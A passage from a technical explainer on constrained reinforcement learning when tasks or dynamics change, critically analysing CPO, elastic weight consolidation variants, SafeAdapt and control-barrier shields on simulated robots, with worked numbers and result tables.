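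Solving this problem exactly for a neural network would take too long, so CPO simplifies it. Let x be the change in the policy's parameters, g the gradient of the surrogate reward, b the gradient of the surrogate cost, and c = J_C(π_k) − d the measured excess. A matrix H describes how fast the divergence grows in each direction. The update solves

maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ.

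The solution points in the direction H⁻¹(g − νb), where ν acts as the Lagrange multiplier but is recomputed from scratch at each update. Because the linear approximation can be inaccurate, CPO then checks the proposed step against the batch and shortens it until the surrogate cost and the divergence are within their limits.

Sometimes no step meets both conditions. The most that any step in the trust region can lower the linearised cost is √(2δ bᵀH⁻¹b). If that comes to 5 and the current cost is 40 above the limit, the limit is out of reach. CPO then ignores the reward and takes a recovery step,

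x = −√(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) · H⁻¹b,

which lowers the predicted cost as far as the trust region allows. Achiam and colleagues added it to repair the occasional bad update. After a switch it may be the agent's main mode of learning. In this example, seven recovery steps pass before the eighth update can reach the limit, and none of the seven tries to improve the reward.

CPO did well in fixed tasks. Achiam and colleagues compared it with a multiplier method that had the same kind of trust region, on simulated robots that had to run in circles or collect apples while avoiding bombs. The multiplier method usually met the limit eventually, but the constraint cost of its four-legged robot spiked at around iteration 350, when the robot learned to run. CPO brought the cost to the limit and kept it close. In most of these tasks, however, a safety margin helped CPO. The constrained cost included an extra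 term, a learned model's estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed time. That model could also be out of date after a switch.

### How much the guarantee allows

Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how unsafe one update can be:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy's actions have in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, √(2δ) is 0.141 and (1 − γ)² is 0.0001, so the bound becomes

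J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + 1,400 ε.

If each step costs between 0 and 1, the discounted cost of an episode cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100. With d = 25, the bound is below this maximum only if ε is less than 0.054. In the earlier example, action A leads to a future cost of 20 and action B to 5. Raising the probability of A from 50% to 57% raises the expected cost in that state by about 1, so ε is at least 1, and the bound allows the cost to exceed d by at least 1,400.

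The agent cannot measure ε either, because ε is a maximum over all states, including those the agent has never visited. The trust region restricts only an average over visited states. To guarantee an excess of at most 1 when ε = 1, δ would have to be about 0.000000005. Smaller steps also make ε smaller, so the real requirement is less strict, but Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that the fully guaranteed version of their update may take very small steps when γ is close to 1, which is why they replaced it with the trust region. CPO's good record in fixed tasks is therefore an experimental result that the bound does little to explain.

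### Why a switch falls outside the guarantee

The proof compares two policies in one environment. Suppose the current policy has a cost of 20, the limit is 25, and the environment changes while the agent is computing its next update. The new policy may be almost identical to the old one, but both now have a cost of 65. The change in the environment added the extra 45, and the bound has no term for such a change.

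Once the agent has collected a full batch after the switch, the bound again compares two policies in the same environment. But it also assumes that the update satisfies the surrogate constraint. An agent within its limit can always satisfy the constraint by leaving its policy unchanged, while one far above its limit may have no update that satisfies it. The agent then takes a recovery step, to which the bound does not apply.

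The proof also uses the true cost advantages, while the real algorithm estimates them with a critic. If a stale critic still gives A the lower cost estimate, the recovery step moves the policy towards A as fast as the trust region allows. The check at the end of the update doesn't detect the mistake, because it relies on the same estimates.

Even a perfect critic would leave the agent with a slow retreat. Imagine a robot that chooses once per episode between two routes. Before the switch both were safe, and the robot learned to take the left one 90% of the time. Now the left route costs 100 and the right one nothing, with a limit of 25. If every update uses the whole trust region at δ = 0.01, the average cost goes

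90, 86, 80, 75, 68, 61, 55, 47, 40, 34, 27, 21.

Eleven policies exceed the limit, and their excess adds up to about 388. Raising δ to 0.04 reduces the number of updates to six but makes the surrogates less reliable. The agent can also recover faster if only a few states are dangerous. Because δ limits the average divergence over states, a policy that needs to change in only one out of ten visited states can diverge ten times as much there, and four updates are enough.

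### Other ways back to the limit

Later algorithms change what the agent does when it is outside its limit. In *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) add a penalty to the trust-region method to deal with infeasible policies, which they attribute to initialization and approximation errors. A switch can also make a policy infeasible, even without these errors.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) restricts a high quantile of the cost as well as its average, and extends the recovery step into a sequence of priorities. If the agent cannot bring the average cost down to its limit within the trust region, it reduces the average. If it can do that but cannot meet the stricter condition, which also counts the spread of costs, it moves toward meeting that condition. It pursues reward only when it can meet both within the trust region. None of these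 updates guarantees that the quantile stays below its limit.

A pure recovery step ignores reward. *SB-TRPO* (Kanwar, Wagner and Ong, 2025) instead combines the reward and cost directions at every step. Each update achieves a fixed fraction of the largest possible cost reduction and uses the rest of its allowance to increase reward. With pure recovery, the agent that starts 40 above its limit and can lower its cost by at most 5 per update needs eight updates, and the excess sums to 180. If it achieves three quarters of the possible reduction, it needs eleven updates and the excess sums to about 234, but it can improve at the new task from the first update.

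*SafeMPO* (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, 2026) moves the policy toward the limit gradually instead of trying to reach it in one projection. The method first solves a simpler problem, without a neural network, whose solution is guaranteed to lie closer to the set of safe policies, then trains the network to imitate that solution. The paper reports more stable learning, particularly early in training, before the policy has learned where the constraint boundaries are. An agent that has just gone through a switch is in much the same situation, so the approach looks promising, but the guarantee concerns convergence and the agent can still violate the constraint before it converges. If each update removed a fifth of the remaining excess, an agent that started 40 over the limit would accumulate a total excess of 200 and need seventeen updates to get within 1 of the limit.

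### Three tasks and a coffee mug

Coursey and colleagues tested CPO on task changes in Safe Continual World, a simulation of a robot arm at a table. The arm learns to close a faucet, then to push a button, then to close a drawer, and then repeats all three tasks. Training on a task lasts 2 million steps each time, or 4,000 episodes of 500 steps. A coffee mug stands at a random position between the arm and its goal. The agent observes the mug's position, and the cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, with 90 for a mug lying flat. The episode continues after a spill, so a mug that falls over halfway through and stays down adds 22,500 to the episode's cost.

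The cost limit of 25 applied to the cost summed over an episode. Coursey and colleagues justify it by saying that a tilt of 25 degrees should be acceptable, but that describes the tilt at one moment. A mug that leans by one degree throughout an episode has an undiscounted cost of 500, twenty times the limit. The limit was therefore much stricter than their explanation suggests, and one spill could put a whole batch far above it.

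The table gives the average and standard deviation over five random seeds and all three tasks. Success is the share of episodes in which the arm completed its task, averaged over learning. PPO ignores the cost. The methods with elastic weight consolidation (EWC) keep network weights that mattered for old tasks near their old values. Safe EWC also subtracts a cost penalty from the reward, and CF-EWC gives less protection to weights associated with costly behaviour.

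| Method | Success | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.89 ± 0.17 | 112,210 ± 245,724 |
| CPO | 0.85 ± 0.24 | 68,818 ± 92,071 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.12 ± 0.22 | 55,758 ± 97,358 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 18,057 ± 20,716 |
| PPO + EWC | 0.88 ± 0.17 | 130,253 ± 207,225 |
| Safe EWC | 0.14 ± 0.24 | 25,014 ± 23,110 |
| CF-EWC | 0.79 ± 0.19 | 126,259 ± 251,985 |

Of the methods that used the cost limit, only CPO completed most of its tasks. The PID variant had the lowest cost, but it almost never succeeded, and an arm that doesn't reach past the mug is unlikely to knock it over. The strict limit may have contributed to the failure of both multiplier methods, since a few spills are enough to cause windup.

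Most of the standard deviations are larger than the averages, so the ranking by cost is uncertain. Part of the spread comes from differences between tasks, which the results for each task bring out:

| Total cost | Faucet | Button | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 289,831 | 4,296 | 42,504 |
| CPO | 106,108 | 8,388 | 91,957 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 30,671 | 121,709 | 14,895 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 23,787 | 4,843 | 25,539 |
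| Safe EWC | 16,750 | 42,172 | 16,121 |

CPO's advantage over PPO comes entirely from the faucet task. In the other two tasks, its average cost was about twice that of PPO, which does nothing to protect the mug. These averages are also very noisy, with standard deviations for CPO of 14,744 on the button and 134,588 on the drawer. The faucet total does not isolate the effect of switching tasks either, because the faucet was the first task and the total for its first visit includes the cost of learning from scratch.

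It is unclear whether CPO met its limit of 25 on average. A total cost of 68,818 over the 4,000 episodes of a visit would be about 17 per episode, which is below the limit. But Coursey and colleagues do not specify whether they summed the costs of individual episodes or the averages of batches. If they summed batch averages, the cost per episode was many times higher.

### Did the arm forget the mug?

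CPO's cost spiked when the task first changed from the faucet to the button, and again when the arm returned to the button later in the sequence. Safe EWC showed no such spikes, and Coursey and colleagues write that it "effectively maintained its safety constraints".

Over the whole button task, however, Safe EWC had five times the total cost of CPO, 42,172 against 8,388, and succeeded in only 39% of episodes, while CPO succeeded in nearly all of them. Safe EWC accumulated more cost than CPO during the rest of the task, although CPO had a conspicuous spike at the switch. The button was also by far CPO's lowest-cost task. Even if all of that cost came from the spikes, it would equal only 8% of CPO's cost on the faucet.

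Coursey and colleagues conclude from the spikes that CPO "catastrophically forgets its adherence to safety constraints when the reward signal changes". Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier ability when a network trains on something new. This is a poor explanation for the first spike. In the first batch after the switch, the arm still runs the network with which it finished the faucet task, so no update could have made it forget anything yet. If the cost is already high in that batch, the old policy does not carry over to the new scene. If the cost climbs over the following updates, relearning is responsible, but the agent may be trying unfamiliar movements without having lost any old ones.

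Forgetting is more plausible on the second encounter, because the arm had by then spent 4 million steps on the drawer and the faucet. But CPO's success rate on returning to the button was also lower than at the end of the first visit, by 0.24 on average, though with a standard deviation of 0.38. The arm may therefore hit the mug because it no longer moves reliably to the button, even if the constraint still influences its updates as much as before.

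An earlier experiment also provides evidence against a general tendency to forget constraints. In *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control of Nonlinear Systems*, Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025) trained CPO on running robots that lose and regain legs. CPO forgot how to run well but had only minor violations. This is a weak test, though, because the constraint was a speed limit, which a robot that runs badly rarely breaks.

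Exploration would explain the first spike even if the agent had forgotten nothing. The button's reward leads the arm into positions that it did not need for the faucet, and the mug is in the way. Violations also rose at the start of new tasks for PPO + EWC, which never uses the cost and so had no constraint to forget. CPO's cost spiked while it was earning more reward than Safe EWC, which had no spike. PPO-Lagrangian fits this explanation less well. It had the highest cost on the button but completed the task in only 28% of episodes, so an agent can have a high cost without making much progress. How often the gripper comes near the mug would be a better indicator of exploration than success.

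A stale cost critic could have caused the same spikes. The critic learned from scenes with a faucet, and after the switch it has to estimate costs for arm positions next to a button. Coursey and colleagues don't compare the critic's predictions with actual costs in the main text or the appendix, so their results can't confirm this explanation or rule it out.

Three measurements would help separate the explanations. Running the faucet policy in the button scene without any updates would show how much of the spike comes from poor transfer. Comparing predicted with actual costs just before and just after the switch would show whether the critic is stale. To test for forgetting, researchers could return the arm to the faucet after it has learned the button and record how often it tips the mug before retraining. The forgetting score that Coursey and colleagues calculate for this benchmark uses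 success rates, so it doesn't measure loss of safety. For now, exploration explains the first spike better than forgetting does, and the second could have several causes.

### Critics that underestimate even without a switch

A cost critic can be wrong before anything changes. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, compared critics' predictions with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The critics of both CPO and the PID Lagrangian method consistently underestimated the cost in several environments. These tasks were fixed, so a large critic error after a switch would not by itself prove that the switch caused it. One would also need to know the error before the switch.

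Gao and colleagues attribute the critic's underestimation of cost to choosing the action with the lowest estimate. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower of the two estimates is 8 in three cases out of four and 12 in the fourth, so it averages 9, even though each estimate averages 10. A critic that learns from its own predictions passes this error on to earlier states. The error does the most harm in high-cost regions, because a reward-seeking agent is more likely to enter a dangerous state when its estimated cost is too low.

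This argument fits methods that explicitly pick the lowest estimate better than it fits CPO, whose critic learns to predict the cost of the current policy. In CPO, the bias could also arise because the critic lags behind the policy, which would make it underestimate a cost that is rising during training. The measurements hold under either explanation, and a switch that raises costs would make the underestimate larger.

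To correct the bias, Gao and colleagues developed MICE, which keeps a memory of unsafe states the agent recently visited. It adds extra cost to any state that resembles them, based on the ten most similar states in the memory. The critic and the constraint then use the sum of the real and added cost. In four navigation tasks with a limit of 25, MICE had far fewer violations than the methods it was compared with, at similar or higher reward. Replacing the memory with a constant extra cost worked less well, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, so the benefit depends on adding cost in the right places.

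After a switch, such a memory could help if the danger still looks the same, as a mug does in front of a button. It would not help with a new kind of hazard until the agent had run into one. The weight on the added cost is another problem. It rises when the critic underestimates, but the formula also multiplies it by γⁿ at the nth update, so the correction disappears as the critic converges. With γ = 0.99, this factor is below 0.007 by the 500th update. If a switch came later than that, the critic could start to underestimate badly and the added cost would hardly change unless someone reset the update count.

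## Remembering old tasks: running robots that lose and regain legs

An agent that returns to an old task could skip the dangerous relearning if it still had its old policy. It usually doesn't, because training on a new task changes the weights that the old policy relied on. Coursey and colleagues tested whether methods that protect old skills also keep a robot within its cost limit. Besides the arm with the mug, they used two simulated running robots that lose and regain legs.

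### Eight phases and one speed limit

The HalfCheetah is a flat, two-legged runner with six motors, and the Ant has four legs and eight motors. Training has eight phases of 1 million steps each. The cheetah's phases are, in order, intact, no back leg, intact, no front leg, no back leg, intact, no front leg, and intact. The Ant follows the same order but loses both back legs or both front legs.

The reward is mostly forward speed, and each step above a speed limit has a cost of 1. The limit is 3.21 metres per second for the cheetah and 2.62 for the Ant. The constrained methods are allowed a total cost of up to 25 per episode. All of these stay fixed, so each switch changes only the dynamics.

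The damage is drastic because milder changes would not make an agent forget. When Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025) first built these tasks, they found that a single policy could handle every phase when only properties such as mass or friction changed.

Forgetting here means lost reward. It is the average reward at the end of one visit to a task minus the average at the start of the next visit, over 20 episodes each. The normalised score divides this by the reward gained through training. The cheetah's results, over five random seeds, were:

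| Method | Final reward | Normalised forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 ± 559 | 0.242 | 7,368 ± 2,759 |
| CPO | 1,536 ± 120 | 0.588 | 495.5 ± 109.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,554 ± 335 | 0.284 | 830.6 ± 453.3 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 1,488 ± 330 | 0.242 | 576.5 ± 280.5 |
| PPO + EWC | 2,037 ± 556 | 0.242 | 6,423 ± 3,476 |
| Experience replay | 505 ± 295 | 0.173 | 666.7 ± 1,181.9 |
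| Safe EWC | 1,631 ± 241 | 0.180 | 393.1 ± 452.4 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 ± 610 | 0.221 | 6,294 ± 3,417 |

The Ant gave a similar picture for cost, but most methods forgot very little:

| Method | Final reward | Normalised forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,282 ± 414 | 0.022 | 9,181 ± 3,031 |
| CPO | 2,709 ± 118 | 0.303 | 886.4 ± 85.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2,676 ± 95 | 0.001 | 1,009.7 ± 368.6 |
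| PPO with PID multiplier | 2,689 ± 93 | 0.013 | 800.6 ± 83.1 |
| PPO + EWC | 3,645 ± 332 | 0.008 | 11,062 ± 2,273 |
| Safe EWC | 2,690 ± 72 | 0.051 | 312.4 ± 65.5 |
| CF-EWC | 3,740 ± 266 | 0.006 | 11,209 ± 1,457 |

CPO forgot by far the most on both robots. PPO with a PID multiplier also enforces the limit but forgot no more than plain PPO, so CPO's result doesn't show that constraints cause forgetting. CPO is the only method in the tables built on TRPO instead of PPO. TRPO learned the Ant's tasks faster, so it had more performance to lose at each switch.

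A low forgetting score can be misleading. With experience replay, which trains on an equal mix of new and stored experience, the cheetah barely learned to run, so it had little to forget and seldom reached the speed limit. Experience replay ran out of memory on the Ant.

The ± figures for these two robots are the average of the standard deviations on the three tasks, as the breakdown by task confirms, so they leave out the differences between tasks. The averages also weight the tasks equally, although the robot is intact in half of the phases.

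### A spring on every weight

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) comes from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. After task A, the method stores the network's weights θ*_A and estimates how much each one mattered. While the network learns task B, training minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (κ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²,

where L_B is the ordinary loss on task B and κ sets how much the old task counts. The extra term acts like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with a stiffness proportional to the weight's importance Fᵢ. For a policy π, the importance is

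Fᵢ ≈ (1/N) Σₙ (∂ log π(aₙ | sₙ) / ∂θᵢ)²,

averaged over N steps of the old task. A weight is important if a small change in it would noticeably alter the probabilities of the actions the policy took.

Suppose task B pulls a weight from 0 toward 1 with a spring of stiffness 1, and would move it all the way to 1 if nothing else acted on it. With κ = 10 and F = 0.9, the old task's spring has stiffness 9, and the weight settles at 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. With F = 0.01, it settles at 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Weights that matter little to the old task can therefore mostly adapt to the new one.

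The formula has a statistical justification. Learning task A gives a probability distribution over the weights, which becomes the starting point for learning task B. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate this distribution by a bell curve around θ*_A whose width in each direction depends on Fᵢ. In their tests on sequences of ten Atari games, agents with EWC learned to play several games, while an agent without it never learned to play more than one at a time. Penalizing changes to all weights equally worked less well in their image tests, because it left too little freedom to learn the new task.

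Coursey and colleagues add one such penalty to PPO for every earlier task, which requires knowing when a task ends. The penalties apply only to the policy network. On the cheetah, adding EWC alone left normalised forgetting unchanged at 0.242. EWC preserves the old policy's behaviour whether or not it was safe, and PPO's old policy was to run as fast as possible. On the intact Ant, PPO + EWC reached a higher reward than PPO (4,852 against 4,076) but also had a higher total cost (17,906 against 14,360).

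### Two attempts to make EWC safe

Safe EWC keeps the springs and replaces the reward by

r(s, a) − βC(s, a), with β = 5.

Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas chose this value by dividing the highest reward of PPO + EWC by its highest cost, so that the two would matter equally. The penalty is severe for the cheetah. Each metre per second of speed earns about one unit of reward per step, so a step above the limit loses as much as the robot would gain by running 5 metres per second faster. The robot would gain by exceeding the limit only if it ran faster than roughly 8.2 metres per second. The intact cheetah averaged between 3.9 and 4.5 metres per second under PPO, which had no penalty.

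Safe EWC is in effect a Lagrangian method with the multiplier, β, fixed at 5. A fixed multiplier doesn't lag after a switch or wind up, and it works here because the reward scale and the speed limit stay the same. If a switch made every reward ten times larger, speeding would increase the robot's net reward once it exceeded the limit by more than 0.5 metres per second. The right β also depends on the units of cost. In the mug experiment, β = 5 subtracts 450 from the reward for each step the mug lies flat, which may be why the arm seldom finished a task.

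Cost-Fisher EWC (CF-EWC) leaves the reward alone and changes the importance of the weights:

Fᵢ ≈ (1/N) Σₙ [1/(1 + cₙ)] (∂ log π(aₙ | sₙ) / ∂θᵢ)²,

where cₙ is the cost of step n. The idea is to protect safe behaviour and let the network forget unsafe behaviour. It lowered the cheetah's total cost only from 6,423 to 6,294, compared with PPO + EWC, and on the Ant the cost rose slightly.

This is unsurprising given the formula. A speeding step has a cost of 1, so its contribution is only halved. If the robot speeds on every step, all the springs become half as stiff, which is equivalent to halving κ. More importantly, weaker protection for speeding does not discourage the robot from learning to speed again, and speeding still earns more reward. In the first phase there are no springs yet, so CF-EWC is identical to plain PPO.

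Coursey and colleagues also tried moving Safe EWC's penalty from the reward to the loss, by adding β times the cost. On the cheetah this gave a final reward of 2,036.6 ± 555.9, normalised forgetting of 0.242 and a total cost of 6,422.6 ± 3,476.4. These figures match those for PPO + EWC to the last digit, so the penalty probably had no effect, though Coursey and colleagues suggest that it was too weak compared with the other terms.

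The penalty in the loss may have failed because training changes the weights according to the derivative of the loss, and a recorded cost is just a number, so its derivative with respect to the weights is zero. Subtracting the cost from the reward has an effect because it lowers the advantage of the actions that led to the cost. The ablation therefore doesn't show that penalties in the loss fail in general. The one in PPO-Lagrangian works because it multiplies the cost advantage by a term that depends on the policy.

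The ablations never test the cost penalty without EWC. They add EWC to PPO, then add either the cost penalty or the modified importance. The drop from 6,423 to 393.1 came when the penalty was added to PPO + EWC. Plain PPO with the same penalty might have done just as well, so the results do not establish that remembering made the robots safer.

### What the totals hide

The total cost per visit that Coursey and colleagues report for the cheetah seems too low to be a sum over every training step. A standard cheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so PPO's final reward of 3,892 on the intact robot requires an average speed of at least 3.9 metres per second. Most steps late in training must therefore have been above the speed limit. Over the million steps of a visit, the cost should have been well over 100,000, but the reported total is 20,007.

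The figures make more sense if each term in the sum is the average episode cost of a training batch. If each batch is 20,000 steps, a visit has 50 batches, and the intact cheetah's average episode cost was 400 with PPO, 32 with PPO-Lagrangian, 21 with the PID multiplier, 17 with CPO and 9 with Safe EWC. On the same reading, CPO's average cost in the mug experiment would be several hundred per episode, far above its limit of 25.

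On these assumptions, an agent that stays exactly at the limit has a total cost of 1,250 per visit. CPO and the PID method were both below that on the intact cheetah. Safe EWC had an even lower total, but it is penalized for every unit of cost, while the others can incur 25 per episode without penalty, so its lower total doesn't show that it exceeded the limit less.

The total also combines the period just after a switch with steady running. Safe EWC's 433 on the intact cheetah could come from a constant 8.7 per batch, with no excess cost. It could also come from five batches at 87 just after the switch and zero afterwards, for an excess of about 308 summed over batches.

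Damage makes the totals even harder to interpret, because a clumsy robot is slow. The cheetah's total costs on each task show how much this matters:

| Method | Intact | No back leg | No front leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 20,007 ± 7,115 | 1,196 ± 661 | 903 ± 502 |
| CPO | 832 ± 89 | 615 ± 201 | 39 ± 39 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,611 ± 591 | 803 ± 658 | 77 ± 110 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 1,075 ± 329 | 536 ± 364 | 119 ± 148 |
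| Safe EWC | 433 ± 138 | 387 ± 607 | 359 ± 613 |

PPO's cost fell by about 95% when the cheetah lost a leg, even though PPO ignores cost on every task. When the missing leg was a front one, PPO's total cost was below 1,250, the total for an agent at its limit. A low cost on a damaged robot is therefore weak evidence that a method enforces its constraint. The Ant is a better test because PPO's cost was still 5,376 without back legs and 7,807 without front legs.

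On the cheetah without a front leg, CPO and Safe EWC rank differently in the two papers. In the 2025 experiments, CPO had a total cost of 630 and Safe EWC 17. In the 2026 experiments, which used the same sequence of tasks but different settings, CPO had 39 and Safe EWC 359. Safe EWC has an advantage on the intact cheetah and the Ant in both papers, but CPO's Ant figures are the same in both, so the second paper doesn't test CPO again there.

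### Just after a switch

The training curves that Coursey and colleagues discuss show more about the period just after a change. Rewards dropped every time the robot lost or regained legs, and violations rose even with Safe EWC. Safe EWC's costs were still lower than CPO's, particularly at the start of a task, before CPO had become safe again.

The earlier cheetah curves show a more gradual change. On the first visits to the intact robot, Safe EWC had higher costs than CPO, and it violated the speed limit less than CPO only by the fourth visit. Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas take this as a sign that the agent remembers the constraint from one visit to the next. It may, but an agent that is simply slow to learn the cost penalty would produce the same curve.

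On the Ant, Safe EWC's total cost was lower than CPO's partly because Safe EWC was slow to learn to run. For the first 4 to 5 million of the 8 million steps, Safe EWC and PPO + EWC moved too slowly to incur much cost, while CPO had already learned to run. Safe EWC's cost stayed below CPO's even after Safe EWC learned to run, but the difference in total cost overstates its advantage.

A robot that has forgotten everything can also look safe at first. When the cheetah lost its back leg for the second time, CPO's reward was on average 2,078 lower than at the end of its first visit to that task. CPO's final reward on the task was only 1,657, so the robot probably started the second visit with a negative reward. It would then have made little or no forward progress, so it was unlikely to break a speed limit.

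A forgetting score for cost would help separate these cases. It could compare the average cost over the last 20 episodes of one visit with the average over the first 20 of the next, and add the highest cost during relearning. The survey *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) cautions that an agent can keep its task performance without staying safe.

### A robot arm after simulation

EWC might do more for safety if the policy it protects is already safe. Josifovski, Gu and colleagues tested this on a KUKA robot arm in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025). They trained a policy in simulation with heavy noise and widely varying joint stiffness and damping, so that it would cope with many possible robots. They then let it keep learning on the real arm and in a realistic simulation of it.

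The arm had to reach a target by turning two joints. Rotating either joint past a safety limit ended the episode and incurred a cost. When the average cost is well above its limit, the learning rule makes updates that only reduce cost, and when it is well below, updates only increase reward. In a band around the limit, the rule combines both kinds of update after removing from each any part that works against the other.

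After pretraining in simulation, the method, called SCDA, adds an elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalty that keeps the policy near its pretrained weights. The penalty does not apply to the reward and cost critics, so they can correct outdated estimates as quickly as the data allow. The arm practised four targets in turn, for 100 episodes each, under a cost limit one-tenth of that used in simulation.

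Josifovski and colleagues compared SCDA with the unchanged pretrained policy and with three other ways of adapting it:

| Adaptation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Reward only, no EWC | The arm sped up, overshot the target and hit its safety limits |
| Reward only, with EWC | The same, without recovery |
| Reward and cost, no EWC | Fast adaptation, but a poor start on each new target |
| Reward and cost, with EWC (SCDA) | Slower adaptation, with little loss on the other targets |

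The second row shows the limits of EWC most clearly. EWC's penalty kept the policy close to one that had been trained to be safe, but the arm still learned to overshoot. As with PPO + EWC on the runners, staying close to old weights did not replace a cost signal.

The last two rows show a trade-off. Without EWC, the policy fit the current target and began the next one with a much lower reward. SCDA with EWC was the only method to improve on the pretrained policy when reward and cost were combined over all four targets. But where the pretrained policy did badly on a target, SCDA took longer to become safe. A strong EWC penalty holds a weight near its old value even if that value now leads to violations. In the earlier example, a weight that needs to move from 0 to 1 gets only a tenth of the way.

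In a harder task, the arm had to position a gripper around a box without colliding with the stand. After 100 episodes of adaptation at one box position, the success rate on the real robot rose from 20% to 60%, and the average cost fell from 0.1 to zero. The success rates come from five seeds and are all multiples of 20%, so 60% may mean three successes in five attempts. Josifovski and colleagues didn't run this task without EWC, so the results give little evidence of how much EWC contributed.

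SCDA assumes that any change in the real robot falls within the range of conditions covered in simulation, and it can't detect a change outside that range. A worn joint may well be covered, but a missing limb would be covered only if the simulation had included one.

### Walls instead of springs

A large enough reward can outweigh any penalty that holds a policy's weights near their old values. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) replaces these penalties with hard limits. Its method finds a range for each network weight and proves that every policy within those ranges is safe on the old task. The agent can then learn a new task with any gradient-based algorithm, as long as it moves any weight that has left its range back inside after every update.

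The designer has to supply a rule that labels each action in each state as unsafe if it could lead directly to an unsafe state. From this the method lists every state in which at least one action is unsafe. It then requires the policy, in each of those states, to give the safe actions a combined probability above

M / (1 + M),

where M is the largest number of safe actions in any such state. To see why this is enough, take a state with two safe actions and M = 2. The safe actions together have a probability above 2/3, so at least one of them is above 1/3. All the unsafe actions together have less than 1/3. The most probable action is therefore safe.

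The proof must cover every network in the box. Anisimov and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which passes ranges of numbers through the network instead of single values. This gives a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of the safe actions. An optimiser then makes the box as large as it can while keeping that bound above the threshold. This part builds on *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025), which developed such regions for machine learning models more generally.

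They tested the method on two small grid worlds, with ten seeds each. In Frozen Lake, the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes, and the new task moves the holes. In Poisoned Apple, it must collect safe apples and avoid poisoned ones, and the new task rearranges them. After the agent had learned the new task, they tested it again on the old one:

| Method | Frozen Lake: dangerous states with a safe choice | Frozen Lake: safe episodes | Poisoned Apple: dangerous states with a safe choice |
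|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without protection | 88% | 10% | 93% |
| PPO + EWC | 94% | 60% | 93% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All three methods solved the new Frozen Lake task perfectly, so staying safe on the old task did not reduce performance on the new one. On larger maps, up to eight by eight squares, SafeAdapt remained perfectly safe on the old task but did slightly worse on the new one. EWC forgot only a little, still choosing safely in 94% of dangerous states, but its episodes were unsafe in 40% of cases because one wrong choice on the usual route makes an episode unsafe.

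Here too, an agent can stay safe while performing worse. SafeAdapt never chose a poisoned apple on the old Poisoned Apple task, but its reward fell from 1.96 to 0.91. The box guarantees only that the agent avoids unsafe actions, and it may not contain a policy that performs well on either task.

The guarantee would prevent violations caused by forgetting when an old task returns, but it does not cover the new task. The agent can still fall into holes while it learns where they are now. If a robot loses a leg, the old safety labels may no longer be right either. *Who Improves the Robot?* recommends checking them against the current dynamics and sensors.

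Even on the old task, the proof assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action. PPO explores by sampling actions, so an agent that resumes learning when the old task returns would lose the guarantee. In the example with two safe actions, the threshold allows almost a one-in-three chance of an unsafe action at each dangerous state. The method also requires a list of all dangerous states, which is possible on a small grid but not for a running robot with continuous positions and speeds.

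## Shields: a vehicle whose brakes weaken

SafeAdapt builds its guarantee into the policy's weights. A shield instead screens each action, so it can keep even a badly trained policy safe. But the screening relies on a model of the environment, and a switch can make that model wrong.

### How a shield picks the allowed actions

Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, put a shield around a simulated vehicle that has to reach a goal without hitting any of ten round obstacles. The vehicle is a "unicycle", a point with a position, a speed and a heading. At each step the policy chooses a force, which accelerates or brakes the vehicle, and a turning rate. For every obstacle, the shield calculates

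h = (distance to the obstacle's edge) − mv²/(2F),

where m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F its maximum braking force. The second term is the distance that the vehicle needs to stop. If h is zero or more for all ten obstacles, full braking will stop the vehicle in time, and the state is safe.

When the policy proposes an action, the shield uses the equations of motion to predict the next state and calculates h there. The action is allowed if, for every obstacle,

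h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) h(current state),

with γ between 0 and 1 (this γ is unrelated to the discount factor). The margin h may therefore shrink by at most a fraction γ per step. With γ = 0.2, a margin of 0.5 can fall to 0.4 in one step but no lower. If the proposed action fails the test, the shield executes the allowed action closest to it. The policy might ask for full acceleration and a slight left turn, for example, and the vehicle would get gentle braking and the same turn.

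This calculation does not use the reward, so if the goal moves to the other side of the map, every state keeps the same allowed actions. The policy may propose more unsafe actions while it relearns, but the shield replaces them and the vehicle still avoids the obstacles. Lagrangian methods and CPO lack this protection.

A switch in the dynamics is different because the formula contains m and F. It also contains the obstacles' positions, and the shield does nothing to prevent a collision with an obstacle missing from its list.

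### Half the braking force

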